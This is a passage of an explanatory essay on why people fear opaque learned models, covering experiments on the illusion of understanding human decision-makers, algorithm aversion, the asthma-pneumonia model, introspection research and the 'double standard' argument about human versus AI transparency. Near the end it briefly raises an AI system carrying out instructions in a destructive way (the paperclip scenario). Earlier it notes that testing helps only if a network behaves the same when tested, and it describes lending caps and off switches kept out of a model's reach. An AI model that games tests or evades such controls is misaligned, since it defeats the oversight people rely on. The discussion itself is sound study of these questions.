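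The two columns of ratings come from different people, so they do not show individuals changing their minds, though random assignment makes the groups comparable. A more serious worry is that the instruction, which begins "If you know it" and invites people to mark gaps, may make them doubt knowledge they really have. The authors also never checked the explanations against what judges or algorithms do, so they infer the illusion from the loss of confidence. But the participants who wrote about an algorithm received the same instruction, and their ratings fell much less, perhaps partly because they had less confidence to lose. That explanation is close to what the authors claim.

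### Why the judge seems familiar

Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the difference to projection. When people wonder how a judge decides, they imagine how they would decide and mistake this for knowledge of the judge. They are less likely to do this with an algorithm because it seems less like them.

If that is right, changing her confidence in her own judgement should change how well she thinks she understands the judge, but not the algorithm. Experiment 2 tested this on 400 people. The authors told some that ordinary people find it easy to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and told the others that it is very difficult. This time each person rated their understanding before and after trying to explain, so the authors could measure how far each person's rating dropped.

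Among people told that the task was easy, the average drop was 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told that it was difficult, the drop was 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference too small to rule out chance. A remark about ordinary people's abilities had changed how well participants thought they understood a judge, though they had learned nothing about judges. Participants' ratings of how well they understood their own way of deciding also correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than with those for the algorithm (0.48).

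Experiment 3 tested projection in the opposite way, by asking some of another 400 people to describe how they differed from the radiologist or the algorithm before rating it. Without this exercise, the average rating before any explanation was 4.17 for the radiologist and 3.23 for the algorithm. With it, the radiologist's average was 3.25 and the algorithm's was 3.51, so thinking about their differences from the radiologist was enough to remove her advantage.

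These results suggest that when people distrust a machine because they cannot see how it works, they may also be overestimating how well they understand other people. Suppose the bank's applicant says she would rather have a loan officer than the neural network, because she can at least understand an officer. She is right that she doesn't know what the network does with her 20 figures. But her sense that she understands the officer may come from imagining how she would decide on the loan herself and assuming the officer does the same. Officers may still be easier to understand than the network, but her feeling that she understands them is poor evidence of it.

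The gap between the human and the algorithm can therefore shrink without people welcoming the algorithm any more than before. In each of the first three experiments, trying to explain the process narrowed the gap by lowering both ratings. An applicant who realised that she understood neither the officer nor the network might end up wary of both.

### From feeling in the dark to distrust

Experiments 1 to 3 measured people's sense of understanding, not their trust or fear. In another experiment, on recruiting, Bonezzi and colleagues found that the illusion of understanding people led participants to trust human decisions more than algorithmic ones. But they point out that projection could also lead people to prefer the algorithm. Someone who knows that she tends to favour applicants like herself may expect a recruiter to do the same. Their account also covers only cases in which people know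 nothing about how the decision-maker works. Some of the illusion remained when the researchers disrupted projection, so it must have other causes too.

Track record could more simply explain at least some of the trust. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, notes that a judge has been through years of training and competition, which suggests that her method is sound, whatever it is. An algorithm with good evidence of its accuracy might earn the same trust without an explanation. On this view, the applicant prefers the loan officer because she assumes somebody has checked the officer's work.

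Evidence of accuracy may not be enough, though. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if the AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose a human alone, and 81% wanted both. The question measured reliance, and people can want a second opinion without fearing the first. But the result suggests that many people want a human involved for reasons that greater accuracy would not remove.

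Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, tested the effect of explanation more directly. Like Bonezzi and colleagues, they found that people overestimated how well they understood human medical decisions, and felt they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's. They also found that this made people more reluctant to use the algorithm, and that a brief explanation of how it worked made them more willing. A trial with online advertisements for a skin-cancer detection app had a similar result outside the laboratory.

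This is good evidence that a feeling of opacity contributes to refusal. The explanation increased people's sense of understanding, but a few paragraphs cannot enable a patient to follow a network's calculations. A company could therefore make people more comfortable with a system without making it easier to follow. The result also does not establish that the people who turned the algorithm down were afraid of it, since they may have thought that a doctor would do a better job.

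### A robot that can say no

The experiments that come closest to measuring fear vary a machine's autonomy rather than its opacity. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed people videos of robots and told some of them that the robots could act autonomously and disregard human commands. Those participants saw robots as a greater threat to human jobs, safety and resources, and to human identity and uniqueness. They also viewed robots in general more negatively and were more opposed to research on them.

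In the terms of the bank example, this experiment varied the robots' autonomy in acting and people's power to stop or correct them. It did not vary opacity, because no group was given a better account of how the robots worked. The two studies can't show whether autonomy frightens people more than opacity does, because Cadario and colleagues measured willingness to use a medical service while Złotowski and colleagues measured perceived threat, and effects on those two scales can't be compared directly. Researchers would have to vary both in one experiment. They could, for instance, describe a loan network that is either readable or unreadable and that either advises an officer or sends out refusals itself, then ask people how threatening it seems.

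Still, these results fit the surveys, in which people who worry about control mention speed, regulation and their own lack of influence. Kennedy and colleagues found that about six in ten Americans want more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) gives the example of Formula 1 drivers who have complained this year because AI now helps determine how their engines deploy power at critical moments. Drivers could understand the whole algorithm and still want to make that decision themselves.

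### When people prefer the machine

Opacity does not reliably put people off taking advice from a program. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people, although they could not see how the algorithm had produced it. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did.

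An earlier result seems to contradict this. *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also watched it outperform a human forecaster. The two findings are easier to reconcile if people start with fairly high expectations of algorithms and lose confidence quickly when they see an error. Opacity explains little of either finding. The algorithm in the 2015 study was no more opaque after its mistakes than before, and participants who had not seen it fail were often content to use it.

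Experiments in which people guess a weight or a test score are weak evidence of how they feel when a machine decides on their parole. The stakes were low, and participants could ignore the advice. Their freedom to ignore it may matter a good deal. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some people adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts before using them. These participants were much more likely to choose the algorithm, even if they could change its forecasts only slightly. They had a little more control over the result but knew no more about how the algorithm worked.

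## Can people control a system they do not understand?

The people who could adjust the algorithm's forecasts may have gained real control over it, or only a feeling of control. Many people who fear learned models think that control without understanding is impossible. They rarely spell out the argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. People control a system only if they can foresee roughly what it will do and notice when it goes wrong.
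2. They can foresee and notice these things only if they understand how the system reaches its outputs.
3. Nobody can understand a learned model in that way.
4. Therefore nobody can control a learned model.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Full control requires foresight and the ability to notice errors, but control also includes the powers to decide what a system is for and to stop it. A bank that could no longer foresee what its system would do would still have both powers. Even if the rest of the argument were right, people would have less control over learned models but would still have some.

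Some learned models, such as a scorecard with three fitted weights, are simple enough for anyone to understand. It is more plausible that nobody can understand a large network, but that depends on what "understand" means. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, describe a very strict standard. They say that if someone halted an opaque program while it was running, no human could account for its state at that moment, reconstruct the earlier states or predict the later ones. A bank manager doesn't need to do any of this. She needs to know, for example, how much a missed payment counts against a particular applicant, and she can find out by changing that figure and running the application again.

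The remaining claim is that people cannot foresee or notice errors without understanding how a system reaches its outputs. Most of the philosophical dispute is about this claim, and much of the evidence comes from medicine.

### Limits that need no insight

People can limit the damage a system does even when they cannot foresee or notice its errors. Suppose the bank doesn't trust its new network and caps the network's total lending at $5 million until the first year's repayments are in. The bank then cannot lose more than $5 million on those loans, whatever patterns the network has learned. At $20,000 each, the 900 bad loans in the earlier example would come to $18 million, but the cap would have stopped all lending after 250 loans, good and bad together.

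The bank can also use something it can count, such as refusals, to trigger an off switch. If the network normally refuses about one applicant in ten, a simple program could send all applications back to the old scorecard on any day when refusals rise above one in five. The bank has to keep the cap and the switch where the network cannot alter them, which is easy when the network only produces a number.

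The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) lists the failings as too little testing, cryptic error messages, operators who weren't trained to interpret them, and no backup mechanism to keep a software fault from becoming a catastrophe. People had written the software line by line, whereas a machine-learning system finds its own patterns. A separate device that cut off the beam above a set dose could have protected patients without anyone understanding the program better.

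But a limit controls only the harm it measures. The $5 million cap does not protect a good applicant whom the network wrongly refuses, and a network that refused everyone would never reach the cap. A hospital also cannot cap deaths the way a bank caps losses, because patients would have to die before the hospital reached the cap and acted.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

Defenders of opaque medical systems point out that doctors have always used treatments they could not explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century and are still not certain how it works. A doctor who prescribes lithium still knows roughly what to expect, can measure the level in the patient's blood, and can stop the treatment. She has all four powers of control, and the two that depend on knowledge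 come from trials and experience with other patients.

Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because these people were developing more cancer, and dying more often, than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical development never win approval, although their developers presumably had a reason to expect each to work.

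If doctors' explanations are this unreliable, then demanding an explanation before using a model may do more harm than good. A hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate opaque one will make more wrong diagnoses, and some patients will be harmed. The defenders don't want hospitals to rely on a high score alone, so they want regulators to treat models more like drugs, by approving them for particular uses, comparing them with current practice in trials that measure what happens to patients, and checking them again later.

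Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, accept that medicine has long used processes it understood poorly, but think the comparison with aspirin is incomplete. Many learned models change as they take in new data, whereas aspirin works the same way from year to year. How an algorithm works also depends on people, unlike the way aspirin works, which is a fact of nature. The first difference matters more for control. Doctors can still rely on a good aspirin trial from 1990, but a trial of a model is evidence only about the version the researchers tested. The bank can deal with part of this problem by freezing its network, but its applicants can still change.

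### Trusting a process without seeing inside it

The most developed philosophical defence of relying on opaque systems is computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek set it out for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2018), and Durán has since extended it to machine learning. According to the theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. The evidence for reliability can come entirely from outside the algorithm. Durán and Formanek name four sources: checks on the program and its results, tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, a history of success and failure, and expert knowledge.

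A high accuracy score is not enough to make an algorithm reliable in this sense. Durán gives the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs and reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, the accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had learned some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still argues that the network's classification could not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects these with the curve of a person's mouth. For an algorithm to be reliable, he therefore requires good technical performance, a sound connection with existing science, and scrutiny by other researchers.

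This makes the theory more plausible but harder to use. Durán acknowledges that he does not settle how to weigh these kinds of evidence when they conflict. He also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. He describes Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, as a success in the United States, although he notes reports that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best judgement. The doctors could see this disagreement without knowing how Watson worked, but they still had to decide who was right.

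Durán and Jongsma add that an explanation may not solve the problem. Engineers often build a second program to explain the outputs of an opaque one, for example by colouring the parts of a scan that mattered most. But a doctor needs some reason to believe that the colours correctly describe what the first program did, and the colours themselves do not give her one, so the engineers have moved the opacity from the first program to the second. This is a good objection to relying on a separate explainer, but it does not apply to a model that people can read directly, such as the bank's scorecard.

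Durán and Jongsma say that a doctor who has good reason to believe a diagnosis still needs moral reasons for treating the patient in a particular way. Véliz and colleagues reply that opaque systems can make it hard to separate these two kinds of reasons. A recommendation of chemotherapy, for example, may reflect a judgement about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life, and the doctor and patient may have no good way to find out what that judgement is. Opacity can therefore weaken even the power to decide what a system is for, because the people using it may not know what aims it serves.

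### The patients who seemed to be safe

The best-known argument for readable models comes from the pneumonia project that Hatherley recounts. The project began in the mid-1990s, and Caruana, Lou and colleagues described it in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The researchers wanted to help hospitals admit the patients at high risk of dying and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, a network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

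The researchers were also training a less accurate program that produced readable rules. One night, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, it learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. At the next project meeting the researchers asked the doctors about this rule, and the doctors thought that it was probably a true pattern in the data. It had come about in this way:

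1. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk for someone with pneumonia, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care.
2. The treatment there was so effective that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.
3. The models received facts such as age, asthma, heart rate and X-ray findings, but not the treatment that followed.
4. The fitting procedure rewarded models for matching what had happened, so the models learned to assign a lower risk to patients with asthma.
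5. A hospital that used these predictions to decide whom to admit could have sent patients with asthma home, without the care that had kept them alive.

An example with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they stay at home, but only 5% die if they go to intensive care, and that 11% of all other pneumonia patients die. The records will show death rates of 5% with asthma and 11% without it. A model fitted to those records will rate patients with asthma as less than half as likely to die as the others. If a hospital follows the model and sends 100 patients with asthma home, 20 will die instead of 5.

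The researchers could not have found the problem from accuracy scores, because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients. Caruana and colleagues used a dataset with 9,847 training patients and 4,352 test patients. The test patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk would usually be right. A model that gave the true risk of leaving them untreated would have scored worse. More patients from the same hospitals would only have made the researchers more confident in the wrong model.

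Nobody observed the neural networks treating asthma as lowering risk. The researchers inferred that the networks must have learned this pattern because a less accurate program had. Retraining the networks without asthma as a factor could have fixed that error, but not the ones nobody had discovered. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive care, a network might recommend sending them home too. The project went ahead with logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but a person could correct this by changing the weight given to asthma.

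Caruana and colleagues returned to these records with a newer kind of readable model. It learns a separate curve for each factor and adds up the results, along with terms for a few pairs of factors:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

chance of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−risk score))

The pneumonia model had 56 such terms, and a doctor could view each as a graph. The graph for asthma showed that it lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor could redraw the graph or set it to zero. Two more graphs looked suspicious, because chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients. The 1990s team had missed both. The 2015 researchers suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The readable model scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a more opaque method. The 2015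 comparison did not include a neural network, but the earlier networks had beaten logistic regression on these records by only about 0.02, so making the model readable seems to have reduced its accuracy little, if at all.

The model did not show why the patterns existed, though. Doctors had to supply the explanation about intensive care. The model's graph for age also shows a jump in risk at about 86, and the paper could not establish whether doctors treat such patients differently or the jump is an accident of the fitting.

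### Was opacity really to blame?

A critic can object that the model made no mistake about asthma, because it correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who should get the care. In his lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) accepts much of this. He says the original model is correct for insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. On the critic's view, the hospital could have avoided the danger by asking whether the records included treatment, without looking inside any model.

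Researchers could also have found the asthma pattern in a neural network without reading its weights, by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predictions. Checking each of the 46 factors alone takes 46 comparisons per patient, or somewhat more because factors such as age can take many values. There are 1,035 pairs of factors, which would be tedious for a person to check but easy for a computer.

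The argument from opacity is ambiguous about what it means to understand how a system reaches its outputs. If it means following the system's internal calculation, then people can notice some errors without understanding the system. If it means knowing how the outputs depend on the inputs, then people can partly understand a neural network by experimenting with it, so it is not obvious that nobody can understand a learned model. The argument needs the first meaning to show that networks cannot be understood, and the second to show that control requires understanding.

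Still, the critic's remedies are harder to apply than they sound. Asking whether the records include treatment raises a general suspicion about the model but does not single out asthma or chest pain. Comparing predictions helps only if someone recognises that the result is odd, and with images there is no short list of factors to change. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2024) describes a system trained on hospital images to identify patients with COVID-19. Sicker patients had tended to be lying down when staff took the images, and the system treated lying down as a sign of the disease. An engineer listing medical factors to check might well have missed posture.

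A clinical trial of the pneumonia model might eventually have exposed the asthma error, but only after some patients with asthma had gone home and died. Because the model's rule was readable, people found the error before it put any patient at risk. This is a good reason to want readable models wherever people would otherwise discover errors through the harm they cause.

### What 5,990 tests can show

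Testing is more informative when the test cases do resemble the real ones. Suppose the bank's network has a flaw that appears in 1 application in 2,000. A single randomly chosen application will fail to reveal it with probability 1,999/2,000, or 0.9995. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of n tests fail to reveal it is 0.9995 multiplied by itself n times, so:

chance of seeing the flaw at least once = 1 − 0.9995ⁿ

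For a 95% chance, the bank needs 0.9995ⁿ to equal 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9995) ≈ 5,990

A flaw that appears once in 2,000 cases has only a 63% chance of showing up in 2,000 tests. Even 5,990 tests without an error do not prove that the network has no flaws. That many tests would reveal a flaw that appears in 1 application in 20,000 only about 26% of the time, and that flaw would affect about ten people a year if the bank handles 200,000 applications annually.

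This calculation does not depend on how the network works, so it is strong evidence against the claim that people can notice errors only in systems they understand. But it assumes that the bank will recognise the flaw when it sees it. The bank finds out that the network wrongly approved a loan when the borrower defaults, but it never learns that an applicant the network wrongly refused would have repaid. Véliz and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. When a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have become dangerous, the patient recovers and nobody can easily tell that the operation was unnecessary. They argue that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment.

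The calculation also assumes that the flaw is as common among real applications as among the test cases. Suppose the network misjudges everyone who earns a living through delivery apps, and nobody else. If these workers make up 1 in 2,000 of the bank's old files, a test on 5,990 files will include about three of them. If a delivery company then opens a depot nearby and they become 1 in 50 of the applicants, the flaw will be 40 times as common as in the tests. If all the old files dated from before delivery apps existed, the flaw would appear in none of the test cases. The chance of finding it would then be 1 − 1ⁿ, which is zero however many files (n) the bank tests.

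A change in the world can make a once reliable model unreliable. In an example from Véliz and colleagues, a model learns that patients from a certain postcode are more likely to have a serious cancer, because a toxic factory operates there. The model is right to use the postcode in doubtful cases. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, so the original tests of the model, though sound at the time, are out of date. The model still uses the postcode, so it now diagnoses serious cancer too often in people from that area.

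The bank can keep testing the network on new cases. If it checks 50 randomly chosen new decisions every working day, it will reach 5,990 in about 120 working days. If the network decides 800 applications a day, a flaw that appears once in 2,000 cases will have affected about 48 people by then. Continued testing can therefore help the bank notice errors, but only slowly, and only if the network behaves the same way when someone is testing it.

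Understanding a system can help with cases that have not yet come up. Anyone who reads the bank's old scorecard can see that it will count against people who often change jobs, because it awards three points for every year in their current job. The bank could therefore decide whether this was fair before any such person applied.

### Scientists who use models they cannot read

Scientists who use learned models in their research face the same problem. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, asks how much control they keep. He adapts two conditions from a theory of human control over autonomous systems such as weapons. "Tracking" requires that a method respond to the standards scientists in the field accept. "Tracing" requires that at least some of them can tell, in the field's own terms, how the method produced its result. Biologists who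 copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, for example, can check each step against agreed benchmarks and use the steps to explain the outcome. The more fully a method meets both conditions, the more control scientists have.

Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity Müller builds on, was pessimistic about machine learning in science. A neural network may represent a single feature of the world across many units, and each unit may help represent many features. Scientists may have no concept that matches what the network represents, so they cannot translate its results into their own terms. Humphreys thought this could make people less central to science.

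Ratti replies that the answer depends on what scientists want to do. If cancer researchers want to explain how a tumour develops, they have to connect the parts of a model with genes and biological processes, and he thinks they cannot do this with the large models that predict best. If they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the model's answers with clinical and laboratory measurements. He concludes that opacity impairs scientists' control over explaining tumours but not over sorting them.

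That probably gives the sorting too much credit. Ratti himself describes networks that take "shortcuts", such as classifying a scan as cancerous because of non-medical information accidentally left in the image. Such a network could match the laboratory's results on every available scan and still fail at the next hospital. Comparing answers with measurements is a form of testing, so it fails as the bank's tests do when new cases differ from old ones.

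Such failures do less harm when scientists check a result before anyone relies on it. Durán describes how researchers used the BenevolentAI system to search biomedical data for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and found baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Doctors can test such a suggestion in a clinical trial without knowing how the system arrived at it. If the suggestion is wrong, the researchers may have wasted a trial. There would have been no time for such a check with the pneumonia model, because the hospital would have used its output to decide who went home that day.

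Ratti also objects that Humphreys looks only at what happens inside the network. Scientists choose the data, define the problem and decide what counts as success. In screening for tumours, they might measure what share of the model's alarms are correct, or what share of the real tumours it finds. A model that finds more of the tumours will usually raise more false alarms, so people have to decide whether finding tumours or avoiding false alarms matters more. These choices give scientists some control, but it is mostly the kind Samuel had over his checkers program. He chose its purpose without knowing which weights it would end up with.

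Using the models may also change what scientists try to achieve. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to explain mechanisms. Large models are much better at prediction and classification, so biologists who adopt them have a reason to pursue those aims instead. Ratti concludes that scientists can have only partial control, because the tools help determine the standards by which people judge them. He thinks all scientific methods probably have some such influence, and he does not measure how far biologists have changed their aims. But if he is right, opacity could gradually weaken scientists' power to decide what their research is for, even when every prediction they check is correct.

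## Are human decision-makers any easier to see into?

A hospital that turns down an opaque model will usually leave the decision to a doctor, and nobody can follow the workings of her brain either. Pande (2018), of the investment firm a16z, used this comparison to defend AI in *Why We Shouldn't Fear AI in Healthcare*, an op-ed for The New York Times. He pointed out that a doctor who explains a diagnosis can mention some of the data she used, but she can't list everything in her training and experience that shaped her conclusion, and she may not be aware of some of it. Since human intelligence has always been a black box, he saw nothing new to fear in black-box AI. He even considered AI more transparent, because engineers can audit and query a model in ways they can't with a brain.

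Berjon, in *Fear the Black Box*, replied that Pande had tacitly assumed that human and machine opacity are of the same kind and that trust depends only on opacity. Berjon rejects both assumptions. A doctor has to retrace her reasoning in steps that another doctor could follow, but nobody expects her to list the neurons that fired. If her conclusion is surprising, she should be able to persuade her colleagues of it. When a learned model produces a surprising diagnosis, it can be hard to tell whether it is "a flash of genius or a bug". If such a system is valuable enough to use anyway, Berjon wants trials as thorough as those for drugs.

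His reply is most convincing if the doctor retraces the steps that actually led her to the diagnosis, but psychologists have found that people's accounts of their own decisions are often wrong.

### Reasons that people supply afterwards

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and when asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

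The shoppers may have denied it to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson concede, and they had no real difference in quality to report. Another of their experiments is closer to a decision about a person. Students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who was warm in one and rigid and intolerant in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm interview found these features attractive, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The second group said that the features had made them like him less, but their dislike of him had made the features irritate them. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant might likewise judge her finances too harshly, then sincerely give them as the reason for refusing the loan.

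Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their behaviour by working out which causes seem plausible, not by observing the causes in their own minds. In several studies, people who had only read about an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. On this view, people will often be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. For example, a doctor who says she diagnosed a fracture because the X-ray showed a broken bone is probably correct.

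Other researchers have tested whether people will explain a choice they never made. Johansson and colleagues asked participants to pick the more attractive of two faces, and in some trials secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, participants reported only 13% of the swaps. In most other cases, they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* adds that these explanations did not differ significantly from explanations of real choices in features such as certainty and emotion.

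Later research makes the effect look less drastic. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate 20 faces on a ten-point scale. The researchers then shifted three of each person's ratings by three points before asking for justifications. Participants missed about 41% of these changes. But when they were told about the trick and tried to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also reports evidence, partly from pupil measurements, that people covertly detect swaps.

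*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings experiment tested whether people knew what caused their decisions, whereas introspection is supposed to observe the process of deciding. This may be a sound defense of introspection, but it doesn't help a refused applicant who wants to know whether her accent caused the refusal.

These findings weaken Berjon's reply but don't refute it. Colleagues can check whether a doctor's reasons support her diagnosis even if she reached it on a hunch, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it. But her colleagues can't tell from the reasons alone whether dislike of the patient made her take his symptoms less seriously.

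### The double standard argument

Pande's comparison has a more careful philosophical version in Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, sets it out in roughly this form before rejecting it:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI be more transparent.
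3. Therefore the demand is a mistake.

To support the first premise, Zerilli and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people are often unaware of their biases and invent reasons afterwards. They also note that appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. They suspect that critics of AI overestimate how transparent people are, and the experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues later supported this suspicion.

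When people give reasons for their decisions, they usually mention only what they believed and wanted. To explain why Mary stayed at home on Saturday, someone might say that she was saving for a house, rather than describe the state of her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think that machines can offer comparable explanations. A car insurer's program could show a driver which factors counted against her, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

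Zerilli and colleagues use their second premise to oppose proposals like one from a House of Lords committee in 2018. The committee wanted to keep AI out of decisions with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation", even if this delayed the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that no judge could meet that standard if it meant revealing how her mind worked. They support a legal right to an explanation, but think that how strict it is should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Critics object that one program can affect millions of people, and Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court can too.

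If Pande is right that engineers can examine a model more thoroughly than a brain, this counts against the second premise. The bank can repeatedly test its network on near-identical applications, while a loan officer would soon notice the repetition. When a decision matters and checking takes little effort, the bank has good reason to check the network, even if it can't check its officers in the same way.

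### Faulty sensors and blue pixels

Some philosophers have used the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people, to argue against the second premise. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 Max, had an automatic system for adjusting its angle. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so the system pushed it down. In the terms we use for people, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and acted on that belief. This description is accurate, but it omits the design fault, the system's heavy reliance on one sensor. Engineers can find and change such a fault much more easily than anyone can rewire a brain. They also chose the design, so they are more responsible for it than an employer is for how an employee's brain works.

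But engineers wrote the aircraft's software, and a printout of the loan network's weights would not expose a fault the way a wiring diagram might. The example is a good reason to examine a system's design where that would help. For a learned model, that may mean examining the training data, the inputs and the safeguards around the model more than the weights.

The same philosophers also challenge the first premise. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 colour values, one for each pixel. It may combine these values in ways that match no human concept. Perhaps it would have answered "dog" if one pixel had been blue, but this isn't a reason in the way that saving for a house is a reason. The network's answers therefore lack even the kind of explanation that people give each other.

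This objection is weaker against the loan network, whose inputs include familiar facts such as missed payments. People also struggle to explain how they recognise what they see. Nisbett and Wilson remark that it would be absurd to ask someone how much she relied on converging parallel lines to judge depth. A radiologist can point to the shadow that worries her but may not be able to say how she tells it from a harmless one.

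### Explanations that commit the person who gives them

When people explain a decision, the explanation can change what they do next. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant because he lacked experience. If she then hires someone with less experience, her colleagues may accuse her of inconsistency, so she has a motive to follow the rule she announced. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping. Her reason may have been a rationalisation when she gave it, but it can become a real reason for her later decisions.

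A separate program that explains a network's outputs usually has no such effect. Suppose the loan network relies on postcode, but the explainer reports that it relies on income, because the two are correlated in the bank's records. The explainer does not alter the network, so its explanation stays wrong until an engineer corrects it. If human explanations tend to become more accurate in this way, people can be more transparent than the first premise implies.

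Choice-blindness experiments offer some support for mindshaping. In one follow-up, participants who had explained choosing a face they hadn't actually chosen tended to pick that face when they saw the same pair again. But participants in the experiment by Sagana and colleagues seldom adopted the altered ratings, so the effect doesn't always occur. When it does, it can help later applicants, but if the recruiter really rejected someone for his accent, he gains nothing when she starts to judge others by their experience. The effect also depends on someone comparing the decisions a person makes, which is unlikely for a loan officer who gets through 200 files a day alone.

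Peters has defended this view of human explanations, but he does not conclude that people should refuse to rely on opaque machines. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), he argues against the philosopher Koskinen that scientists can take appropriate responsibility for what an opaque system does, and that trust in AI-based science does not require full transparency.

Another objection to the second premise is that decision-makers owe people due consideration. Suppose the loan applicant missed her payment because she was in hospital. A loan officer can listen to this and decide whether it should count, even if the officer could never describe the brain processes behind that decision. The network has no input for her illness, so even if its refusal came with as good an explanation as the officer could give, her circumstances would not have been considered. But the old scorecard, which anyone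 can read, also leaves out her illness. The objection is therefore less about opacity than about letting any fixed procedure make the final decision.

### Is human opacity safer?

Hill is willing to grant that AI may be as transparent as people are. He objects to the second premise because he thinks the hidden processes in AI are more dangerous than those in people. Human thinking evolved slowly, in similar environments, and works in much the same way in everyone. Opaque AI changes quickly, and engineers train it on very different data for different goals. Hill cares about how far a decision-maker's hidden processes are "stable, uniform, and safe", and he thinks people do better on all three.

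His most dramatic example comes from writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who fear that an AI system might carry out its instructions in some strange way and turn the universe into paper clips. No human would choose this, however obscure their motives. Such a system would be no safer if it could give plausible reasons for its decisions, as people do, and those reasons might hide the danger.

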